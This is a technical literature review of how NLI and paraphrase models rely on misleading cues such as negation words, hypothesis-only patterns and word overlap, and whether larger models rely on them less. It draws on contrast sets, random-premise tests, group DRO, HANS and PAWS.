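*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends this kind of editing for datasets in general. A contrast set is a test item together with small edits of it that usually change the correct answer. The paper recommends that the researchers who built a dataset write the edits, without checking which ones fool a model. Its main measure is consistency, the percentage of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. A model that ignores the edited part of the input gives the same answer throughout a set, so its consistency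 is zero on sets where the correct answer changes.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them NLI, and tested only one model on each, so their results can't show an effect of model size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and its consistency was 59.0%. On the four datasets where people were also tested, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited items weren't much harder in themselves. Gardner and colleagues warn that although a contrast set can reveal a model's failures, a good score doesn't confirm that the model has succeeded, because nobody can write every possible edit.

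Language models can now write the edits, but a classifier's score can depend heavily on which model writes them. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) tested a single SNLI classifier on contrast sets from seven language models. The classifier scored 86.3% on the original items, 80.6% on GPT-4o's edits and 48.6% on Llama 2 13B's. Weaker models probably wrote more edits that didn't match their intended labels, so some of the classifier's correct answers would be marked wrong. A gap of 20 or 30 points between two models tested on different edited sets is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

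### Random premises and the effect of size

The test by Elazar and colleagues needs no editors. It takes items that a model labels entailment or contradiction and replaces each premise with one from a random other item in the same dataset, five times per item. Two unrelated sentences are nearly always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. The score, called attentiveness, is the percentage of answers that change. They preferred this to deleting the premise because a full-input model was never trained on items without one, so an odd answer might only be a reaction to the unfamiliar input.

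They checked 50 swapped pairs by hand in each dataset. The neutral label was correct for all 50 in MNLI but for only 70% in SNLI, so they left SNLI out. SNLI captions often mention the same few kinds of people, and annotators assume that "a man" in both sentences is the same person. Under that assumption, a random premise about a man at a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about someone hiking.

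The test covered ten datasets and four tasks: NLI, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension, and reasoning about images and text. Fine-tuned models scored between 46.9% and 81.8% on MNLI, but 97% or more on two other NLI datasets, RTE and WANLI. Models didn't always ignore the rest of the input when the data contained strong cues. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, models did very well when given the question without the right passage, yet models given the full input changed at least 97% of their answers when the passage changed.

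RoBERTa-base scored 73.4% on MNLI, almost exactly its average on the hand-edited SNLI items, but the two groups of researchers drew different conclusions, both reasonable. A score of 73% is fairly good on the hand-edited items because they require a new inference. It is less impressive on the MNLI items, since recognising that two random sentences are unrelated ought to be easy.

For MNLI, Elazar and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a size comparison, with two sizes from each of six model families:

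| Family | Attentiveness, base (%) | Attentiveness, large (%) | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.6 | 64.3 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.4 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| DeBERTa | 78.8 | 68.6 | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| T5 | 81.3 | 71.5 | 85.8 | 89.3 |
| T5-1.1 | 46.9 | 79.4 | 60.9 | 90.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 86.1 | 90.4 |

In five of the six families, the large model was more accurate than the base model but 4 to 10 points less attentive. The exception is T5-1.1, whose base version had barely learned the task. The pattern held when Elazar and colleagues compared the models on the same items, so it doesn't come from scoring each model on a different set. It appeared only on MNLI. On RTE and WANLI, nearly every model was close to 100% attentive.

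Prompting gave different results, and whether larger models were more attentive depended on how they had been trained. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 with further training on 1,836 tasks phrased as instructions. Without examples in the prompt, its attentiveness on MNLI rose with size, from 66.5% for the base model to 94.8% for the large one and 98.9% for the XL version, which has about 3 billion parameters. The original T5's attentiveness fell with size, from 76.6% to 72.9% and then 70.5% at 3 billion. T5 had already trained on labelled data from GLUE, a collection of tasks that includes MNLI, so it was closer to a fine-tuned model than to a prompted one. After Flan-T5 was fine-tuned on MNLI, its base model was also more attentive than its large one.

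Examples in the prompt could reduce attentiveness too. Attentiveness in an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 fell from 92.9% without examples to 62.0% with nine, while its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%. Elazar and colleagues suggest the model may have memorised MNLI items. Alternatively, it may have answered neutral too readily without examples, which would raise attentiveness and lower accuracy.

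The test leaves out items that the model labels neutral, so it can't detect the problem that RoBERTa-base had with neutral hypotheses. Also, since random sentences share few words, a model that only checks for word overlap would do very well on it.

### Training on changed premises

Changing the training data can have a larger effect than changing the model's size. When Elazar and colleagues added examples with randomly swapped premises, labelled neutral, to T5-large's MNLI training data, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. T5-large was evidently able to respond to the premise in these cases, but it may only have learned to spot unrelated sentences.

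Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT-base on 8,300 items, a mixture of original and edited ones. It scored 64.6% on edited premises, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of ordinary items. The benefit didn't carry over to other tests. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports that RoBERTa-base did no better on MNLI after training on the same mixture than after training on ordinary SNLI items, and did worse when the hypotheses included an irrelevant negated phrase. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edited data strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, which is plausible because "no" was among the words that workers most often added when rewriting an entailed hypothesis as a contradiction.

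In December 2025, Román Jaimes reported better results with edits written by a language model. Consistency on a difficult benchmark rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, and accuracy on ordinary items was 88.4%.

### Tests on later models

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, replaced every premise in a sample of SNLI items with "Something is happening." Almost any hypothesis is neutral given that premise, so a model that recovers the original labels more often than chance must be using the hypothesis. A fine-tuned RoBERTa recovered 51.4% of the labels on items that a hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 28.1% on items that the classifier had got wrong. RoBERTa therefore relied on cues in the hypothesis when the premise was uninformative, but this doesn't show how much it relies on them when the premise is informative.

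Ignatev and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a much more capable model, but gave it a picture generated from the premise instead of the premise text. It recovered 45.5% and 37.0% of the labels, a much smaller gap than RoBERTa's. This isn't a fair test of model size, because a picture always shows something specific and the prompt told GPT-4o what should count as neutral. They didn't run this test on GPT-4o with text alone.

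As of December 2026, no study appears to have tested several sizes of one model, all trained the same way, on the same items with hand-edited premises. The nearest substitute is the random-premise test, but its comparisons within a model family stop at about 3 billion parameters.

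## Negation words: accuracy by group and added-phrase tests

Editing premises tests how far a model depends on the whole hypothesis, whether or not it contains a negation word. Two other kinds of experiment isolate negation. In one, researchers group ordinary test items by whether they contain a negation word and compare accuracy across the groups. In the other, they add a phrase containing "not" to every hypothesis without changing the correct label.

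### Six groups of items

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MNLI into six groups, based on which of the three labels an item has and whether it contains negation. An item counts as negated if it contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which Gururangan and colleagues had found to be strong signs of contradiction. The list omits "not", the most common negation word, so the groups reveal little about how a model handles it.

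The training set has 206,175 items, and only 1,521 of them (0.7%) are entailments with a negation word. If the test data had the same proportions, a model could get every such item wrong and lose less than one point of average accuracy. Researchers therefore report the accuracy of the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of [ accuracy on group g ]

After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT labelled 82.5% of test items correctly overall but only 65.7% in its worst group. It labelled at least 99.9% of the training items correctly in every group, so it had memorised the counterexamples without learning enough from them to label new ones reliably.

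The rarest group does not always have the lowest accuracy. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used the same six groups and found that neutral items with negation were the hardest. BERT-base got 62.1% of them right and RoBERTa-base 71.3%. That group had only 87 items, so the models differed by eight items, which could be due to chance.

Many of BERT's errors in the worst group are made with high confidence. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) excluded the MNLI items on which BERT's confidence was lowest in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. With only the most confident half of the items kept, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst group. A strong cue would produce confident errors like these, but so would mislabelled test items.

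### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a measure of error) over all items, so a group with 0.7% of the items has little influence. Sagawa and colleagues proposed a different objective, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

minimise, over the model's parameters, max over groups g of [ average loss on group g ]

The method keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, so items from those groups change the model more. This requires knowing each training item's group, but the model isn't given the groups at test time.

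Group DRO barely improved worst-group accuracy, which was 66.4%, when BERT was trained until it fitted the data. By then the loss was close to zero in every group, so the method had almost nothing left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 1.4 points lower with group DRO.

Simply giving rare groups more weight didn't improve worst-group accuracy on MNLI. It reached 64.8% after a search over training settings, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the reweighting overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

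These models were all the same size, so changing the training objective was enough to gain about 11 points. BERT evidently had the capacity to do much better on these items than it did with ordinary training.

### Worst-group accuracy as BERT grows

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when only the model's size changes. They varied BERT's depth (number of layers) and width (vector length), and trained each version on MNLI in the ordinary way for 20 passes through the data. One set of models started from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. The dimensions follow an earlier collection of compact BERT models, so the largest model is probably about the size of BERT-base.

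Worst-group error fell as depth or width increased in the pretrained models, but size made almost no difference in the randomly initialised ones. The larger pretrained models therefore seem to have benefited from what they learned in pretraining rather than from extra capacity alone.

Pham and colleagues report 67.5% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on MNLI and compare it with the 77.7% that group DRO achieved in 2019. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that knowing the groups during training raises worst-group accuracy by about ten points. The paper shows the BERT size trend only in graphs.

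A lower worst-group error doesn't prove that larger models rely less on negation, because a model that improved equally on all six groups would also do better on its worst one. Evidence of lower reliance would be a shrinking accuracy gap between otherwise similar items with and without the cue, or a falling share of errors in which the model answers contradiction.

### Why another study found that size hurts

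*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict Pham and colleagues. An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit all its training data. On two image datasets, making models larger improved average accuracy but increased worst-group error.

One dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task was to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people in the training data are men, so gender is a misleading cue. The worst-group test error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. On the other dataset, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

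The studies trained their models differently. Sagawa and colleagues gave each group equal total weight, as follows:

weight of an item = 1 / (its group's share of the training data)

Applying this rule to MNLI's six groups would raise negated entailments from 0.7% of the total loss to a sixth. A small model that can't memorise those examples has to find features that work for every group. A larger model can memorise them and use the negation cue for everything else. Its training loss then falls to zero while it still relies on the cue, and the weights have no further effect.

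In ordinary training, a small model has no such pressure to learn from the rare groups, because errors on them add very little to the training loss. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size when they trained without the weights. Small models therefore had no advantage over larger ones, which is compatible with Pham and colleagues' results. The studies also differ in pretraining, since Pham and colleagues enlarged pretrained networks, whereas the 2020 experiments widened a network trained on the task or added random combinations of features from a fixed pretrained one.

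Simulations in the 2020 paper show that whether larger size is harmful depends on the training data. When 90% of the training items were in groups where the cue agreed with the label, large models did worse than small ones on the other groups, but they did better when the groups were balanced. The harm also disappeared when the cue was much less informative than the features that determine the label.

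Ordinary training can favour a cue simply because the cue improves accuracy on ordinary data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a version of this for regression models by showing a trade-off between test loss and dependence on the misleading feature.

Published results for the six negation groups seem to cover only encoders with up to a few hundred million parameters. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) measures worst-group accuracy on MNLI for prompted models, but its groups are genres, such as telephone conversations, and it merges entailment and neutral into one class. A prompted model could be equally accurate in every genre and still make errors on sentences containing "never" in all of them.

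### Whether negation is a spurious cue at all

Negation is a poor fit for the usual definition of a spurious feature, which is one that predicts the label in the training data but shouldn't affect the answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but deleting "not" removes the contradiction, so a model that ignored "not" would be making a mistake.

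They separate two properties of a feature:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an item's label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item with a different label would produce the label in question.

To estimate necessity, they used a language model to replace the feature in 20 sampled items, then relabelled the results themselves. Negation scored 0.8. For comparison, an artificial cue they had added to MNLI, "!!" placed mostly in neutral hypotheses, scored 0 because punctuation doesn't change what follows from a premise. Twenty items give only a rough estimate, but the difference is clear. Negation is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient, and a model goes wrong when it treats negation as sufficient.

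Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious partly because they start from different principles. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two. The first is that no single word in a language task should predict the label, so any such correlation is spurious. The second is that a correlation is spurious when no direct causal link explains it. The correlation between "never" and contradiction in MNLI is spurious under the first principle but only partly spurious under the second, because the word affects what a sentence means but crowdworkers also overused it when writing contradictions.

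Joshi and colleagues point out that rare combinations of label and feature often involve harder constructions, such as double negation. A model with no bias towards contradiction could therefore still have lower accuracy on negated entailments, and part of the gap between groups may be due to this difference in difficulty. Larger models could close that part just by understanding more constructions.

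Successful training should not make a model insensitive to negation, because the model still needs to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from RoBERTa-large's internal vectors whether an item contained negation. The classifiers were right 86.7% of the time when RoBERTa-large had been trained in the ordinary way and 89.8% when it had been trained with group DRO, so group DRO had not removed the information.

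Ravuru and Srivastava tried to separate the effect of a word from the effect of its meaning. They had GPT-4o rewrite items to remove a surface pattern while preserving the relation between premise and hypothesis. To remove a negation word, for example, one could replace "is not open" with "is closed". If the tested model's probability for contradiction then falls, the wording must have contributed to its answer.

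A second check used items that contain a cue but have a different correct label, since a model relying on negation should answer contradiction too often on these. In the MNLI data, the odds of a contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but this doesn't show whether a model uses the cue. Together, the two checks confirmed that BERT-base used nine of the ten patterns studied and RoBERTa-base used six. RoBERTa didn't depend on the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. RoBERTa's longer pretraining is a more likely cause of this difference than size, as in the earlier comparisons of these two encoders.

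### Adding "and false is not true"

Another way around the problem is to add a negation that doesn't affect the label. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began by examining 100 errors made by a leading model of the time. They attributed 13 to negation words that led the model to answer contradiction. In one, the premise that enthusiasm for a Broadway show "dwindles" entails the hypothesis that the show is "no longer enthusiastically attended", but the model answered contradiction.

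For their test, they added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. The phrase is always true, and joining a true statement to a hypothesis doesn't affect whether the premise supports it. A second test added "and true is true", which has no negation. The six models, all older than BERT, had these accuracies on the matched set:

| Model | Normal (%) | With "and true is true" (%) | With "and false is not true" (%) |
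|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's recurrent network | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Chen and colleagues' recurrent network | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| Simple recurrent network | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 |
| Average | 70.5 | 53.3 | 47.2 |

Adding the negated phrase lowered average accuracy by about 23 points, while adding the phrase without negation lowered it by 17. About three-quarters of the drop therefore came from adding any odd phrase. At most six points are due to "false" and "not", and the test can't separate the effects of those two words.

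The types of error also make a fall in accuracy on this test poor evidence that models rely on the negation cue. If the models had taken "not" as a sign of contradiction, they should have wrongly answered contradiction more often. Naik and colleagues instead found that the additional errors were wrong neutral answers, and they suggest that the extra words made the hypothesis look less similar to the premise.

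Training on the phrase didn't solve the problem either. Naik and colleagues added a copy of every training item with the phrase attached and retrained the simple recurrent network, which then scored 68.9% on the negation test. It scored 49.0% when they changed the phrase to "green is not red", because it had learned to ignore only the original phrase.

Pretrained transformers had similar trouble. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that the negated phrase reduced their accuracy to below 60%. Most of the errors by BERT and XLNet were again entailments labelled neutral. Low word overlap is a less convincing explanation here, because one copy of "and true is true" cut XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but further copies, which reduced the overlap even more, brought it back almost to normal. Prompted models have also been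 tested, but under conditions different enough to need separate treatment.

The nearest evidence for comparing encoders by size is the accuracy that *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports on MNLI pairs where the added negation does affect the meaning. Elazar and colleagues measured the ordinary accuracies below for the same four encoders.

| Encoder | Ordinary MNLI (%) | Pairs with added negation (%) | Difference |
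|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.5 | 63.5 | 20.0 |
| BERT-large | 86.3 | 67.5 | 18.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 86.8 | 67.1 | 19.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.1 | 69.9 | 20.2 |

The large encoders did better on the negated pairs, by 4.0 points for BERT and 2.8 for RoBERTa. But they also did better on ordinary items, so the difference between the two columns stayed at about 20 points. The columns come from separate training runs, so differences of a point or so mean little. There is no evidence in the table that tripling an encoder's size helps with negation in particular.

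### Over-reading negation and failing to process it

A model can fail on negated sentences in opposite ways. It can treat any negation as a sign of contradiction, or it can behave as if the negation weren't there. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these failures, but the wrong answers can. *ScoNe* (2023), a benchmark for reasoning about negation, has items in which both sentences are negated. Two simplified examples show what each kind of model would answer:

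| Premise and hypothesis | Correct label | If negation is ignored | If negation means contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| He does not own a dog. He does not own a collie. | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| He does not own a collie. He does not own a dog. | neutral | entailment | contradiction |

Fine-tuning on SNLI or MNLI would be expected to make models over-read negation, but tests of pretrained models without such fine-tuning have mostly found the opposite failure, insensitivity to negation. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested whether negation changed the words BERT predicted, using sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" from a 1983 study of human readers. *Life after BERT* (2022) notes that BERT was insensitive to negation in the less natural sentences, and found that RoBERTa did respond to it. A larger version of ALBERT, another encoder, sometimes got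 negated items right by accident, as when it predicted "vegetable" after both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a".

*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) compared sizes more directly and found that the large version did better than the base version in both the BERT and RoBERTa families. It uses pairs of linked sentences in which negating one sentence should make the model much less likely to repeat a certain word. BERT-base's predictions hardly changed. RoBERTa-base's predictions of the repeated word fell by 20.7 and 46.7 points, depending on which sentence was negated, but a control change without negation also caused a fall of 21.3 points. RoBERTa-large's fell by more than 50 points in both cases and changed only slightly in the controls.

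Accuracy on negated questions doesn't always improve steadily as models grow. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on NeQA, their set of negated questions, rose with size, fell, or fell and then rose, depending on the model family and the prompting method. They explain this by splitting the task into answering the question and understanding the negation. Question answering improved steadily with size, while understanding of negation stayed low and then rose sharply.

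A simplified calculation shows how these combine. Suppose each question has two options, q is the chance that the model can answer the question without the negation, and n is the chance that it takes the negation into account. If the two are independent, it gets the negated question right either by succeeding at both or by failing at both:

accuracy = q × n + (1 − q) × (1 − n)

| Invented model | q | n | Accuracy on negated questions |
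|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The medium model does worse than the small one because it can produce more of the correct answers to the questions without negation, but still responds to the negated versions as if the negation were absent. Comparing only two sizes on the same side of the turning point could therefore suggest the wrong trend for larger models.

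Models can also improve on negation without getting larger. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, extra pretraining on tasks about negation enabled RoBERTa-large to beat a question-answering model about twice its size. Its accuracy was 0.6 to 1.6 points higher on a benchmark of questions involving negation.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined how decoders handle negated sentences internally. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "not" or "cannot", with one correct answer for each version. The models preferred the correct answer on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. In a typical error, a model answered that an animal that cannot fly is a bird.

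Adding the negation still shifted the models' preference towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of the pairs, but not always far enough for them to choose it. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to the later layers, where some attention components (the parts that move information between words) promote words commonly associated with the topic. In a prompt about an animal that cannot fly, for example, the word "fly" still makes "bird" more likely. When they switched off the attention components in later layers, Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to as much as 67.8%, and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%.

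This shortcut makes models give negation too little weight, the opposite of the error caused by the cue in SNLI and MNLI. A prompted model could therefore avoid the old bias towards contradiction and still get negated hypotheses wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo 2 at different points in its pretraining and found that its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off. They did not study words such as "nobody" or compare different sizes of the same model.

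## Word-overlap tests on models of different sizes

Most of the evidence that larger models stop relying on misleading cues comes from tests of word overlap, not tests of negation or hypothesis-only cues. Entailed hypotheses often reuse the premise's words, so a model can learn to predict entailment whenever the two sentences share many words.

### Three heuristics and where they fail

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a diagnostic set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around this habit. It targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each leads to the answer entailment under a different condition, and each fails on pairs like these:

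| Heuristic | Answer entailment if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

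Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence has full word overlap. McCoy and colleagues kept the three parts separate by excluding from each part any pair that fits a narrower heuristic.

The HANS pairs come from 30 templates. The second example uses the template "The N near the N V", where each N is a noun and V is a verb. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs where it gives the right answer and five produce pairs where it doesn't. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000, and in half of them the premise entails the hypothesis. The vocabulary is simple enough that any noun can plausibly go with any verb, so a model can't succeed by judging which hypotheses sound likely.

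HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in its sentence pairs. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but most readers would assume he didn't, which suggests contradiction. Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, so McCoy and colleagues count both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. A model that picks one of the three labels at random therefore gets about 33% of the entailed pairs right and 67% of the others, or 50% overall, since half the pairs are entailed. A model that always answers entailment also gets 50%, so entailed and non-entailed pairs need separate scores.

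BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, got 95% to 99% of the entailed pairs right in each of the three parts of HANS. On the non-entailed pairs it got 16% right for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent. It got none of the pairs that only swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer. People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Unlike BERT, crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of pairs, getting 75% of the entailed and 77% of the non-entailed ones right. Three linguists averaged 97%.

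BERT-base was large enough to do better on HANS. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to its training data, it scored 100% on every part of the test. Some of this improvement probably came from memorising the templates, since BERT scored 0% on one kind of passive sentence when they left that kind out of the added data.

### Why HANS became the usual test of size

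HANS is a poor test of hypothesis-only and negation cues. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", so the label can't be determined from the hypothesis alone. The templates also contain no "not", "never" or "nobody".

HANS is probably popular because it is practical. Its labels follow from the templates, so nobody has to edit or check each item. Its 15,000 non-entailed pairs allow much more precise comparisons than the small groups of negated items in MNLI. Most importantly, models that differ by a few points on MNLI can differ by 20 or more on HANS.

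### From 4 million to 355 million parameters

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned ten encoders on MNLI and tested them on all of HANS. They used two training programs, Hugging Face's standard one and their own. The results below are averages over 3 to 16 runs.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, standard program (%) | HANS, standard program (%) | HANS, own program (%) |
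|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
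| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rises by 15 points while HANS accuracy stays close to chance (50%). The small models were evidently learning something about the task, but not when word overlap is misleading. HANS accuracy rises only in the larger models, and the size at which it starts to rise depends on the training program. With the standard program, BERT-base is barely above chance and accuracy jumps at BERT-large, whereas BERT-base already reaches 69% with the other program.

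That 15-point gap for a single model is almost as large as the gain from BERT-base to BERT-large with the standard program. Bhargava and colleagues note that the architecture was identical and that published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava got 52.4%, with 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. Comparing a BERT-base score from one study with a BERT-large score from another could therefore greatly exaggerate or hide the effect of size.

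Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of size. ALBERT-base has about as many parameters as BERT-mini but scores about 16 points higher on HANS. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it has 12 layers, like BERT-base, with a tenth of the parameters. Depth and width may matter more here than the number of separate weights. RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large with about a third of the parameters.

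### One pass through the data and six

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, studied size and training length together. For NLI, they used only the lexical-overlap part of HANS, and they summarised each model's results in one number:

HEUR = accuracy on items that agree with the heuristic − accuracy on items that contradict it

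A model's HEUR score is 100 if it always follows the heuristic and 0 if it does equally well on both halves. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned each model six times on MNLI, with different seeds and two learning rates, and reported the median. They tested each model after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and after six.

| Encoder | Epochs | MNLI (%) | Entailed pairs (%) | Non-entailed pairs (%) | HEUR |
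|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

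The RoBERTa results are the clearest case of a larger model relying less on a cue. After one epoch, RoBERTa-base still labelled about nine in ten non-entailed pairs as entailments, while RoBERTa-large got most of them right. Yet their scores on the ordinary MNLI test differed by only 1.9 points.

A low HEUR score can be misleading, because random guessing would score 0. After six epochs, BERT-base scored 18.5, slightly better than RoBERTa-base's 21.2, but its accuracy over both halves was only about 53%, compared with 87% for RoBERTa-base. BERT-base no longer labeled nearly every pair as entailment, but it had not learned to tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

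The same problem affects the smaller BERT models. Bandel and colleagues list a HEUR score of 71.2 for BERT-medium after one epoch, which looks better than BERT-base's 93.7, but BERT-medium's overall accuracy was 49%. Their entries for BERT-mini and BERT-medium also don't match the changes they report between one and six epochs, though they would if two of the rows were swapped. These two models are therefore weak evidence for any trend in HEUR.

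Medians also hide differences between runs, which can be large. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across runs of the same BERT model.

### The rest of HANS

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, extended the comparison to 19 fine-tuned models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. The 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on SNLI scored highest on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, at 98.9%. DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 184 million parameters and was trained on MNLI, scored 98.5%.

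The subsequence and constituent parts were much harder. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on their usual test set, the best scores were 70.3% and 71.2%. A model that has learned that word order matters, as the lexical-overlap pairs require, may still wrongly treat a clause after "if" or "unless" as entailed. Bandel and colleagues' description of the lexical-overlap part of HANS as practically "solved" by RoBERTa-large shouldn't be extended to the whole set.

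Training data affected accuracy on the harder parts of HANS. Gupta and colleagues trained the same T5 model on WANLI, an NLI dataset they consider higher in quality, and its accuracy was no lower on any part of HANS than on WANLI itself (78.3%).

### Paraphrases with the same words

Paraphrase detection offers a similar test outside NLI, where the heuristic is to call any pair of sentences with high word overlap a paraphrase. PAWS is a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The pairs come from swapping words and from translating sentences into another language and back. Bandel and colleagues trained models on question pairs from Quora, then tested them on the version of PAWS built from Quora questions.

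| Encoder | Epochs | Non-paraphrases right, base (%) | Non-paraphrases right, large (%) | HEUR, base | HEUR, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 9.3 | 19.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA | 1 | 17.5 | 23.9 | 71.8 | 74.5 |
| ELECTRA | 6 | 35.1 | 42.0 | 54.4 | 51.7 |

Size helped much less here than on HANS. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on non-paraphrases was only 2 percentage points higher than RoBERTa-base's, and its HEUR score was slightly worse. The best model, ELECTRA-large, had an overall accuracy of 56.6%. About 28% of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored about 72%.

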